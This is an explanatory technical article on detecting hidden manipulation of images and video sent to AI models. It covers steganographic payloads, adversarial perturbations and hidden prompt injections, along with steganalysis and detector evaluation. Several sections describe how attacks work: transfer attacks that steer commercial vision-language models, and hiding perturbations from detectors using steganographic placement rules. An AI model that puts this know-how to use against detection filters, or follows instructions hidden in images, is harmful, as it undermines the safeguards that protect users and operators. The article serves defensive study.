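# Detecting hidden adversarial manipulation in image and video inputs to AI models

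## Hidden changes in images and video, and where a filter can catch them

Hidden adversarial manipulation is the deliberate alteration of an image or video so that an AI model misreads it or follows an instruction planted in it, while a person viewing it notices nothing unusual. Detection draws on two older fields: steganalysis, which tests ordinary-looking files for statistical signs of a hidden message, and adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs built to make models fail. The practical aim is a filter that blocks, cleans or passes each file before a model acts on it. What a filter can catch depends mostly on how the file was changed and how far into the model's processing its checks reach.

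### Pixels and encoders

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. *Images and Convolutions*, by Athitsos, gives the usual scale as whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image is usually described as three such grids, one each for red, green and blue (MIT OpenCourseWare). A colour image 1,024 pixels on each side therefore contains just over three million numbers, and a video is a sequence of such images, called frames. Nobody can see the difference between a pixel at 120 and the same pixel at 121, but a program processes them as different numbers, so there is a lot of room for hidden changes.

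An image encoder turns this grid of pixels into the numbers the rest of the model works on. It first cuts the picture into small square patches. OpenAI's cost calculator for its vision models, for example, counts a 1,024 × 1,024 image as 32 × 32 patches, or 1,024 in all. The encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers that mix information between patches. The output describes content more than colour, so photographs of two different dogs can produce similar outputs even if their pixels have almost nothing in common.

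How the encoded image is used depends on the model. CLIP, a widely used open model that places images and texts in one shared space, can classify an image by comparing its encoding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest phrase as the label. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and usually answers in text, adds a projection step that converts the encoder's output into a form its language model accepts. The language model then answers using the converted image and the user's question.

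The encoder is often a small component. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models whose encoders held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But in this design the language model has access to the picture only through the encoder, so if the encoder's output describes an ambulance, the language model has only that description to work from.

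### Three kinds of hidden change

Hidden changes sort most usefully by who, or what, decodes them.

Steganography hides a message, called the payload, in an ordinary file so that its presence goes unnoticed. The payload is meant for a separate program. The simplest method replaces the lowest bit of each pixel value with a bit of the message, which changes each value by at most 1. The recipient's program holds a key, which determines where the bits lie and often how to decrypt them. A colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels can hold about 390 kilobytes this way, roughly the text of a short novel. The scheme needs no AI model, though whether a model could read such bits unaided is a separate question.

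An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so that a model gives an output the attacker wants. It contains no message and takes effect only through the model's own computation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, describes the altered files as similar to the originals but able to shift a model's predictions to the attacker's choice. In an example from August 2026, Zini, Addad and Kapusta, who worked at the French defence and technology company Thales, altered a photograph of a military tank so slightly that the two versions look the same. A vision-language model described the original as a military tank and the altered copy as an ambulance.

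A hidden instruction is text, or another signal in an image, that a model follows and a person does not notice. It is a form of prompt injection, which means planting commands in material that a model was only supposed to process. The model reads the change as content, as it would read a street sign in a photograph. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reports on a harmless-looking image file that could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. The underlying weakness is not limited to images. According to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), an explainer from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, generative AI has difficulty telling harmless requests from malicious instructions.

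Common usage mixes the three, and the confusion has practical consequences. In June 2026, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) described work at Florida International University on adversarial perturbations, which are tiny computed pixel changes. In tests on the open model BLIP-2, the altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. Six days later, the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor covered the same research in *Vdor v jezikovne modele prek slike*, but described the attack as malicious instructions hidden inside photographs, which the model recognises and carries out. A security officer who had read only that version might reasonably scan incoming images for concealed text, which these images don't contain.

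Each kind of hidden change leaves different traces. A payload disturbs the statistics of the lowest bits and may not change the model's answer. A perturbation adds a faint noise-like pattern to the pixels, but the more telling sign is inside the model, where the encoder's output no longer matches what the picture shows. A hidden instruction has to be legible to the model, so the right enlargement, contrast or scaling may make it legible to another reader too. A file can contain more than one of these changes, and finding no payload is very little evidence that the others are absent.

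### How small the change is

The usual definition of a perturbation takes one line. Let x stand for all the pixel values of the original image and δ for the list of changes, one per value. The altered image is

x′ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The budget, ε, is the most that any single value may change, up or down. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) write this condition as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest entry of δ, ignoring its sign. Researchers generally rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 first, so budgets appear as fractions with a denominator of 255.

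Changing the lowest bit of a pixel moves its value by 1/255, about 0.4% of the range. A typical budget for an adversarial perturbation is 8/255, about 3%, so a pixel at 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. That is eight times the size of a lowest-bit change but still hard to notice, because on most photographs it looks like slight camera noise. Budgets vary between experiments, and results at different budgets are not directly comparable. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026), a study of a detector for CLIP, uses 3/255. The tank picture used ε = 0.05, about 13/255. Zini and colleagues also tried ε = 0.20, or 51/255, but a change that large is hard to call hidden.

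The budget limits the size of the changes but not their arrangement, and most of an attack's effect comes from the arrangement. Suppose a model computed its score as a plain weighted sum of pixel values, Σ wᵢxᵢ, so that a perturbation shifted the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If each δᵢ has size ε and a random sign, most of the terms cancel, and for n values with weights of similar size w the typical shift is about εw√n. If the attacker gives every δᵢ the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the shift is εwn. One common version of CLIP takes in 224 × 224 colour images, so n is 150,528 and the arranged change shifts the score about 390 times as far as random noise of equal size. Real encoders are not weighted sums, so the figure is only an illustration, but it suggests why a detector that only measures how noisy a picture is will struggle, because a harmless photo from a cheap camera in poor light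 may contain more noise than an attack adds.

### From file to answer

When someone scans an A4 page at 130 dots per inch and sends it to a vision-language model, the file reaches the filter as a string of bytes containing a header, perhaps some metadata, and compressed picture data. At this point, a detector can check whether the file matches its declared type and whether extra data follows the end of the picture. If the file is a JPEG, the detector can also examine the compressed values, where some steganographic tools place their payload. Formats differ enough that each needs its own checks, and a service may accept several. OpenAI, for example, accepts PNG, JPEG, WEBP and non-animated GIF files.

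Decoding turns the bytes into the full grid, here 1,075 × 1,520 pixels. Tests on the lowest bits belong at this stage, because the next step usually scrambles those bits.

That step is resizing, which Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide describes for its Claude models. Claude processes an image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels. The scanned page would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, but the limit in Anthropic's worked example is 1,568. The service therefore shrinks the page to 924 × 1,307 pixels, then pads the bottom edge to reach 924 × 1,316, a multiple of 28 in both directions. Shrinking removes about a quarter of the pixels and makes each remaining one a blend of neighbouring original pixels. A lowest-bit payload will rarely survive this intact, although an attacker can prepare an image whose message appears only after shrinking.

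A filter that checks only the full-size file thus inspects a different picture from the one the encoder receives. Anthropic recommends that developers resize images before uploading them, so that their copy matches what Claude processes. The advice is about keeping pixel coordinates aligned, but it applies equally well to security filters.

Next, the encoder processes the image, and a detector with access to the model can read the values passed between the encoder's layers. Wan and Yang take these values from the fourth, eighth and twelfth blocks of CLIP's encoder. They reuse the pass the classifier makes anyway, so the check adds only 2.62 milliseconds per image. These values are probably the most informative place to look for a perturbation, but customers who use a commercial model through an interface that returns only answers cannot see them. They can run an open encoder as a stand-in,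 but a perturbation aimed at one encoder may barely disturb the other.

The last place a filter can check is the model's answer. A detector there might use the model's confidence in its output, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, point out that a successful perturbation can still produce a confident prediction. Their detector gathers more evidence by comparing the encoded image with a fixed set of general phrases, unrelated to the classifier's labels, and checking whether the pattern of similarities resembles those from clean images. It also alters the image slightly and measures how far that pattern moves. Where the model can send email or run code, a check on the answer has to finish before the action starts, which limits how long the check can take.

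Video follows the same route frame by frame, and a filter can also check the consistency between frames. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish sparse attacks, which alter a few frames, from dense ones, which alter all of them. Many systems pass only a sample of frames to the model. If the filter samples different frames, it can miss a sparse attack that reaches the model, which is the same problem that resizing causes.

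### What the attacker knows

How hard a perturbation is to produce depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for each successful evasion of a classifier. They use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation with white-box access to a substitute model, then uses the finished image on the real target.

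The tank-to-ambulance picture came from a white-box attack on the image encoder alone. Zini and colleagues ran the same procedure on 1,000 random pairs of photographs, trying to make each of four small open models describe the first picture as though it were the second. At ε = 0.05 this worked for 41% of pairs on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. When the goal was only to make the description wrong, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four. That result is somewhat less certain, because a small language model judged whether two one-sentence descriptions differed in meaning. In the first test, the same method and perturbation budget gave a twentyfold difference between models, so a vulnerability measured on one model is a rather poor guide to the vulnerability of another.

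White-box access is a realistic assumption for many capable models because they are public. Models of different sizes can also share an image encoder. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has the same one as the 3-billion-parameter version, so anyone who downloads the smaller model can study the larger one's encoder.

Keeping a model private does not fully protect it either. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tried transferred attacks on five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 1,000 image pairs for each. On average, 66.7% of the attacks steered the model towards describing the attacker's chosen picture, with rates ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The best earlier method they tested averaged 45.2% on the same models. Transfer is probably the case for a filter's designer to plan around, because it works without any reply from the target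 model. An attacker who leaves a file for some unseen system to collect later gets no answers back, and so cannot use methods that depend on repeated queries.

Knowing the model is also different from knowing the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector it must evade, and results against other attacks can greatly overstate how well a detector works. The attacks in Wan and Yang's tests had white-box access to the classifier but did not try to evade the detector, so the figures below from those tests apply to that situation.

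### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means that manipulation is more likely. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the filter flags an input. The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags.

Suppose five clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four manipulated ones score 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The choice of threshold gives quite different filters:

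| Threshold | Clean images flagged | False-positive rate | Manipulated images flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The awkward image is the clean one at 0.7. Any threshold high enough to clear it also lets through the manipulated image at 0.6.

AUC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random manipulated input above a random clean one. For example, five clean and four manipulated images make 20 pairs. If the manipulated image has the higher score in 17 of them, the AUC is 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

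A filter with a high AUC can still be useless. For example, a detector that scores 99% of clean images below every attack and the remaining 1% above every attack would have an AUC of 99%. But an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand clean images would have to set the threshold above every attack's score, so the detector would catch nothing. For a filter that handles large volumes, the detection rate at a stated, low false-positive rate is a more useful measure than AUC.

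Wan and Yang set their detector's threshold on 50,000 clean photographs, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, and then tested it on 100,000 others. It flagged 27 of these, a rate of 0.027%. With so few false alarms the true rate is uncertain, and they give an upper limit of about 0.037% at 95% confidence. Against a standard white-box attack, the detector caught all but one of the 3,066 images that had fooled the classifier (99.97%). The strongest rival detector, TTP, caught 95.56% and raised 89 false alarms.

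A detector's detection rate varies with the attack, and its false-positive rate with the kind of clean images it receives. With its threshold unchanged, TTP's detection rate fell from 95.56% to 59.08% when the researchers switched to a different attack at the same budget. In the same study, they set the threshold of another detector, GeoLID, to give a false-positive rate of 0.5% on everyday photographs, but it then flagged 57% of clean satellite images. Resetting the threshold on satellite images cut the false-positive rate to 0.2%, but the detection rate dropped from 84% to 29%. An operator therefore has to measure both rates on the kind of material the filter will receive. The operator also has to estimate how much of that material is hostile, because when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false-positive rate.

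## Testing pixels for traces of embedding

A message in the lowest bits of a photograph is invisible, but writing it there changes how often some pixel values occur and how closely neighbouring pixels match. Steganalysis tests for those changes in the full-size decoded image, without needing the original picture or the key. Researchers built these tests to find messages and later tried them on adversarial perturbations. The tests worked well in the laboratory but much less well once attackers borrowed techniques from steganography. Anyone protecting an AI model also needs to know whether a payload in the lowest bits affects the model at all.

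### Pairs of pixel values

In binary, the pixel value 60 is 00111100 and 61 is 00111101. They differ only in the last bit, so a program that overwrites this bit with a message bit can turn 60 into 61 or 61 into 60, but never 61 into 62. The 256 possible values form 128 such pairs. Embedding changes some pixels from one value in a pair to the other, but the total number of pixels in each pair stays the same.

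Suppose 100 pixels in a clean image have the value 60 and 40 have the value 61. A program then hides an encrypted message by overwriting the last bit of every pixel. Because the message's bits look random, each of these 140 pixels ends up at 60 or 61 with equal chance, and both counts move towards 70. They will rarely reach exactly 70, but they will be much closer together than 100 and 40. Counts of 74 and 66 would be typical. Unusually similar counts for such a pair of values are therefore a warning sign of a hidden message.

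Westfeld and Pfitzmann turned this observation into a chi-square test in 1999. In the ordinary form of the statistic, with m for the average of the two counts, a pair scores

χ² = (n₆₀ − m)²/m + (n₆₁ − m)²/m.

The clean pair scores (30² + 30²)/70 = 25.7. If coin tosses set the last bits, the score would average about 1 and exceed 25 less than once in a million tries. The test adds up the scores for all pairs and calculates how likely that total would be if every last bit were random. A small total is the suspicious result here, whereas most statistical tests flag a large one.

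The test works best when the message fills the image. If it occupies only some of the pixels, scattered at random, the pair stays uneven:

| Share of pixels carrying the message | Expected count of 60 | Expected count of 61 | χ² for these counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 | 25.7 |
| 25% | 92.5 | 47.5 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 85 | 55 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 0 |

At 25%, the pair is still far from the even split that coin tosses would give, so the test detects nothing. If the program fills the picture from the top down, an analyst can get round this by testing only the top strip, but that doesn't work when a key scatters the bits. Some programs also add or subtract 1 at random instead of overwriting the bit, so 61 can become 62 and the pairs no longer even out. The test can also give a false alarm on a clean picture with a very smooth spread of brightness values, because its pairs are fairly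 even to begin with.

Recent detection rates are low. In *Invisible Injections*, Pathade (2025) hid instructions for vision-language models in images by several methods, and chi-square analysis flagged 34.7% of the resulting images. Two related tests of the lowest bits flagged 41.2% and 38.9%. Pathade also reports that 94.7% of the images showed no significant deviation in a chi-square test, which is hard to reconcile with the 34.7% figure unless the two tests differed. The chi-square test is probably best used as a quick check for careless use of old embedding tools. It does not help detect adversarial perturbations, which can change a pixel by eight levels or more and need not stay within the pairs of pixel values that the test compares.

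### Predicting each pixel from its neighbours

Later methods use the relationships between pixels. The hidden signal is hard to detect this way because the scene varies far more than the signal does. Brightness may differ by 100 levels between a roof and the sky next to it, while embedding changes a pixel by 1. The detector therefore first removes the scene by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and keeping only the prediction error, called the residual.

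One early filter predicts a pixel as half the sum of its four side neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of its four corner neighbours. If the side neighbours are 118, 120, 121 and 119, and the corner neighbours are 117, 119, 120 and 120, the prediction is 239 − 119 = 120. If the actual pixel is 121, the residual is 1. In a smooth patch of sky, nearly all residuals are close to zero, whatever the shade of blue.

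The detector then rounds the residuals and caps the large ones, so that each can take only a few values, and counts how often each pattern of neighbouring residuals occurs. With five possible values, four residuals in a row can form 5⁴ = 625 patterns. The sky in a clean image contains many runs of 0, 0, 0, 0. Changing a pixel by 1 changes its residual and those of the pixels around it, so embedding makes the runs of zeros rarer and patterns such as 0, 1, −1, 0 more common. No single pattern is proof of embedding, so a classifier learns from many clean and altered images which shifts in the counts tend to go with it.

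Two feature sets built this way became standard, and *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes both in detail. SPAM, from 2010, uses the simplest prediction, that a pixel equals the one next to it. It keeps differences from −3 to 3 and records how often each difference follows each possible pair of earlier ones. That makes 7³ = 343 numbers for the horizontal and vertical directions together and another 343 for the diagonals, or 686 in all. The spatial rich model, from 2012, uses 45 predictors and patterns of four neighbouring residuals, and describes each image with 34,671 numbers. Using many predictors makes a message harder to hide, because an embedding method that leaves one predictor's errors unchanged will often change another's.

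This rich model still does well on some recent methods. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) reports results for schemes in which a neural network hides one picture inside another. The model detected one scheme with 80% accuracy and all the others with more than 99%. But a whole picture is a very large payload, and a shorter message is harder to detect because it changes fewer pixels. Theorems give conditions under which a message is too small, or too well matched to its image, for any test to find.

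### Detectors that learn their own filters

In the rich model, experts chose the predictors by hand and trained the classifier separately, whereas neural detectors learn the predictors and classifier together. The best known neural detector is SRNet, published by Boroumand, Chen and Fridrich in 2018, which *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a widely adopted baseline. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, SRNet preserves fine detail, where a payload leaves its traces. Ordinary classifiers benefit from pooling, which merges neighbouring values and discards that detail. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) explains that steganalysis networks avoid pooling for this reason, and that they need large training sets and a carefully staged training process to learn such weak signals.

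Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors against twelve embedding methods in *Stego Battlefield*, the broadest recent comparison, using hateful memes and harmful text instructions as payloads. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Half the test images carried payloads, so a detector that flagged every image would score 0.667. On one of their two image collections, the two best neural detectors averaged about 0.997 for hidden pictures and 0.97 for hidden text. The rich model averaged 0.796 and 0.581, so on text it did worse than flagging every image.

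SRNet's scores on the same collection ranged from 0.447 to a perfect 1.000, depending on the embedding method. The low scores may reflect its training more than its design, since Sun and colleagues used only 7,200 images from that collection and trained each detector for half an hour or less. The rich model also did poorly, despite reaching 99% in the image-in-image study. Differences in embedding methods, classifiers and photographs could all contribute to that gap. Such differences would also make it hard for a buyer to compare two products by their published accuracy.

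Defenders tend to be limited by a lack of examples, not by speed. Most of the detectors needed about 1.3 to 1.5 milliseconds per image, while some of the embedding methods took tens of hours to train. *StegGNN* (2026) introduces a new embedding method and reports that SRNet needed at least 100 pairs of clean and altered images before it could recognise the method's output with over 95% accuracy. An analyst who has the embedding program can easily make that many pairs, but one who has only intercepted files, with no clean originals to compare them with, may not be able to get enough.

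### Unfamiliar cameras, settings and embedding methods

All of these detectors learn what clean images look like from a training collection, but the images that reach a filter come from other sources. Specialists call this problem cover-source mismatch. The "cover" is the clean image that receives the payload.

When a sensor captures a picture, the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in the next, but later processing links neighbouring pixels together. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) shows this with one raw photograph developed in two ways. After denoising, neighbouring residuals tend to have the same sign, and after sharpening they tend to have opposite signs. The patterns that a residual detector counts therefore depend on the editing software as well as on any payload. A detector trained on lightly processed photographs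 can mistake sharpening for embedding, or miss a payload in a denoised image. Compression matters just as much, because JPEG rounds the image data in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, more coarsely at lower quality settings, and even a slight error in the assumed setting can substantially degrade a detector.

Abecidan and colleagues measure the damage as regret:

regret = (error on the new images after training elsewhere) − (error on the new images after training on that kind of image).

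If a detector trained on studio photographs misclassifies 30% of a batch of phone pictures, and one trained on similar phone pictures misclassifies 10%, the regret is 20 percentage points. The remaining 10% is due to the difficulty of the phone pictures themselves, and more closely matched training data would not remove it.

One remedy is a more varied training set, such as the ALASKA collection, which contains 80,000 images from 479 sensors. Variety alone is not enough, though, because some mixtures of sources work worse than a small, well-chosen one. Another approach is to keep several detectors and use the one whose training images best resemble the new batch, but this requires knowing how the batch was processed.

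Abecidan and colleagues try to work out the processing from the images. Their method, TADA, starts with raw photographs and a few hundred unlabelled images from the new source. It adjusts a small 3 × 3 filter until the residuals of the filtered photographs vary together in the same way as those of the new images, then compresses the results with the new images' JPEG settings. The analyst can embed messages in some of these imitations and train a detector on the whole set. The researchers report substantial gains over older remedies. But the analyst has to know the embedding method, and the new images must all be greyscale and share one processing history and one set of JPEG settings. An earlier version of the work, *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024), states that the method cannot work effectively on images with different processing histories,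 and suggests sorting them into groups first. A filter that accepts pictures from the open internet would have to do this sorting constantly. It could start with the JPEG settings, which every JPEG file contains in readable form.

An unfamiliar embedding method or kind of payload causes the same problem. Sun and colleagues describe the drop in performance as "catastrophic" in both cases, while the embedding methods they tested mostly kept working on new photographs. An attacker can easily exploit this by picking an unusual camera or editing program, which makes a mismatched detector less sensitive and lets the attacker hide a larger payload without triggering it.

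The pattern also extends beyond steganography. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) presents a detector for adversarial images produced by tampered super-resolution models, which are networks that enlarge pictures. The detector uses how an image's detail is distributed between coarse and fine scales. In each trial, the researchers trained it on two network designs and tested it on a third. Its accuracy was 96.6% on one unfamiliar design and 86.4% on another. On the last, it flagged none of the manipulated images, and its accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing.

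### What a 97.4% result can show

*Information technology for detecting hidden threats in multimedia* (Denysiuk, Savenko and colleagues, August 2026) reports a detector with 97.4% accuracy and a 0.8% false-positive rate. The detector examines an image's fine detail together with a log of the system calls a computer makes while processing the file, such as requests to create a process or write to memory. Including the log is sensible because some malicious files do nothing unusual until a program opens them.

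The test data cannot show that the detector works. The images came from two steganalysis collections and a set of AI-generated pictures, and the logs came from MalNet, a separate collection that the researchers describe as typical of malware and botnets. Each test item paired an image with a log that the image had not produced. If the researchers paired altered images with malicious logs and clean images with harmless ones, a model could reach a high score from the logs alone. The result for very small payloads fits that explanation. At one hidden bit per hundred pixels, the new detector was right 84.2% of the time, compared with the 52% to 58% that the researchers report for older image-only detectors. The AI-generated pictures offer another shortcut, since telling a generated image from a photograph is a different task from finding a payload.

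If the terms have their usual meanings, the four rates published by Denysiuk and colleagues also cannot all describe one test set. They report a detection rate of 96.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.8%, a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 97.2%, and an accuracy of 97.4%. Given the first two rates, a precision of 97.2% requires about 22% of the test items to be malicious, but the accuracy would then be 98.5%. An accuracy of 97.4% requires about 58% to be malicious, but the precision would then be 99.4%.

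The researchers label the table "simulation results", which is fair. A real test would open each file in a monitored program, record the calls the file causes, and report how well the image half of the detector works alone. Until someone runs that test, the 97.4% is very weak evidence of how the detector would perform on files in the field.

### Steganalysis of adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation contains no message, but it changes pixels without regard to their neighbours, so in principle a residual test should detect it. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tried this with the neighbour filter from the sky example. Their detector averages the residuals over the whole image, giving less weight to areas where neighbouring pixels vary a lot and prediction is unreliable. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean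 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, then attacked the 10,000 test images at many budgets. The detector flagged no clean images in any of their tests.

The attacks had full access to two digit classifiers. One had ordinary training, and the other's training had included attacked images, which makes a model harder to fool. The detection rate depended heavily on the budget:

| Budget ε | In levels out of 255 | Attacks on the ordinary model flagged | Attacks on the hardened model flagged |
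|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 102 | 100% | 84.8% |

Larger changes are easier to find because they push pixels further from their predicted values. This makes the detector useful alongside a hardened model, which resists the small changes that the detector misses. When Schöttle and colleagues combined the two, at least 96% of the attacked images were either flagged or classified correctly at every budget. However, the table shows that the detector alone caught nothing at a budget of 13 levels, and a typical budget on photographs today is only 8.

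In a 2019 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Liu and colleagues used the much richer feature sets on ordinary photographs. They took 40,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, attacked an image classifier called VGG-16 with four methods, and trained a separate detector for each method. They also improved the features by giving more weight to residuals where an attacker would be likely to change the image, which they estimated from the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel.

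The results were good even for small changes. Against the simplest attack, at a budget of 2 levels, the plain rich model flagged 97.9% of attacked images and 2.4% of clean ones. The hardest attack to detect was Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for the smallest change that works. Against it, the improved model flagged 93.4% of attacked images and 7.7% of clean ones. At that rate, a filter would wrongly stop about 77,000 of every million clean images.

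Each detector was tested only on the attack it had been trained on, which made the test easier. Liu and colleagues suggested running a series of detectors, one for each common attack, but their false alarms would add up. They also argued that their method resists direct attack because it isn't a neural network.

In 2020, Bonnet and colleagues tested these ideas on newer classifiers and could not reproduce the rich model's results. They trained their detectors on one simple attack, set the false-positive rate at 5%, and tested four attacks. The rich model caught between 65% and 80%, a colour version of it 81% to 92%, and SRNet 93% to 95%. Encouragingly, SRNet did as well on new attacks as on the one used in training.

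Bonnet and colleagues then tried to evade detection. They applied steganographers' rules for placing changes where they disturb an image's statistics least, such as in textured areas, to an adversarial perturbation. SRNet's detection rate fell from 93.3% to 44.2%, and to 20.7% when the rules allowed more freedom. The colour rich model caught only 3.8% of attacked images, below its 5% false-positive rate on clean ones. The attack still fooled the classifier about 88% of the time, as often as before. The changes were almost three times as large overall, but still invisible.

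The attacker needed only published steganographic methods and did not tune those perturbations against SRNet, so an attacker who knew the detector would presumably do better. Retraining SRNet on such images might recover some of the loss, but Bonnet and colleagues left that for later work. All of these experiments also used image classifiers from 2020 or earlier. A perturbation aimed at a vision-language model's encoder also has to alter pixels, so it probably leaves similar traces, but the detection rates from these experiments can't be assumed to apply to it.

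### Whether hidden bits affect a model

Steganalysis can often find a hidden payload, but it is less obvious that AI models need protecting from one. The main evidence that they do is a 2025 study by Pathade, which embedded 200 short prompts in images and tested eight vision-language models, including GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaVA. The hidden prompts influenced the model's answer 24.3% of the time. The study gives individual rates for seven of the models, ranging from 14.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 36.8% for the open model MiniGPT-4. Harmless control prompts registered as successes 2.1% of the time.

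The embedding method made a large difference. A neural network trained to embed text reached 31.8%, and a method that alters the image's frequency components reached 22.7%. An enhanced lowest-bit method, which picks suitable pixels and sometimes overwrites up to three bits, reached 18.9%. Plain lowest-bit embedding reached 6.3%, not far above the control rate.

That last figure is likely to be low, because resizing scrambles most individual bits, as in the scanned-page example, and patch encoding weakens what is left. Suppose a program overwrites the lowest bit of all 768 values in a patch of 16 × 16 colour pixels. About half the values change, some up and some down, so most of the changes cancel, and the patch's average brightness typically shifts by about a fortieth of one level.

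Even an encoder that received the bits intact would have trouble reading them. To extract the lowest bit, it would have to tell odd pixel values from even ones. Odd and even values alternate at every step from black to white, and the difference is unrelated to what the picture shows, so ordinary training does not reward learning it. The encoder would also need the key, which the model does not have.

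The neural method's training used features from the target models, which would explain how it succeeded almost a third of the time. It searches for pixel changes that push the model's computation in a chosen direction, so it is much closer to an adversarial perturbation than to a payload. The size of the changes also supports this comparison. Pathade reports an average image quality of 38.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about three levels per pixel value, compared with about 0.7 for overwriting every lowest bit.

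Some of the other results call for caution. Plain visible text laid over the image succeeded only 8.2% of the time, a third as often as the hidden prompts, although models read visible text far more easily. The study counted even a subtle influence on the answer as a success, judged by keywords and similarity of meaning, so changes in the picture may account for part of the effect. The claim that people could not see the changes is also doubtful. Viewers picked out the altered image 54.2% of the time, and the stated margin of error excludes 50%, yet Pathade reports no significant difference from guessing. The study is decent evidence that small computed changes can influence these models, but it gives little reason to think that the models decode hidden bits.

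A payload could still harm a model without being read, by acting as noise. In July 2026, Shukri, Qutub and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Vision Models Against Steganographic Perturbations*, measured how embedding changed the accuracy of four image classifiers:

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85% | 78% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 88% | 84% |
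| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 85% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 86% | 84% |

The two models that divide the image into patches lost the least accuracy, while ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, which examine small neighbourhoods of pixels, lost more. Shukri and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a single altered pixel is only 1/256 of a 16 × 16 patch. Many of the images that ResNet-50 newly misclassified were ones it had originally recognised with low confidence, such as a bird at 55%.

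These drops are probably an upper estimate for plain lowest-bit embedding in large photographs. The figures pool three embedding methods, including a neural one, and the images were 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged to 224 × 224 for the models. If the payload was embedded before the enlargement, each altered pixel grew to cover about 49 pixels, whereas shrinking a large photograph blurs the changes. The test used 1,000 images, so the two-point drops amount to at most 20 images. Shukri and colleagues conclude that CLIP and EfficientNet lost no accuracy, which contradicts their table.

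A true payload can put a model at risk if the model has help decoding it. Sun and colleagues cite an attack by Li and colleagues in which a language model recovered harmful requests from innocent-looking images and acted on them. An AI agent that can run programs could do the same with an ordinary lowest-bit message if something tells it which program to run. The agent must be able to read that instruction, which might appear in the user's message or in visible text, and a filter is more likely to catch the attack there than in the pixels.

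For a filter's designer, a payload is therefore mainly a sign that someone is using the image to move data or send commands to other software, which is reason enough to block it. The filter has to check the pixels, because the model's response gives almost no indication that an image has been altered. When Shukri and colleagues tried to tell altered images from clean ones by the classifiers' outputs, they got an AUC between 51% and 61%.

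## Detecting manipulation from the model's own response

An adversarial perturbation, unlike a payload, has to change the model's response. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but it must shift the model's internal values far enough to produce a wrong answer, often into combinations that ordinary pictures rarely produce. A detector can look for this shift by altering the image slightly to see whether the answer holds, comparing the model's internal values with those for clean images, or checking the model's description against the picture.

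### Whether the answer survives a small change

The classic early method is feature squeezing. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reasoned that an attacker calculates a perturbation for one exact set of pixel values, so a slightly coarser copy of the picture will often get its correct label back. A clean picture usually keeps the same label either way. The procedure has four steps:

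1. Run the classifier on the image and record the probability it gives to each class.
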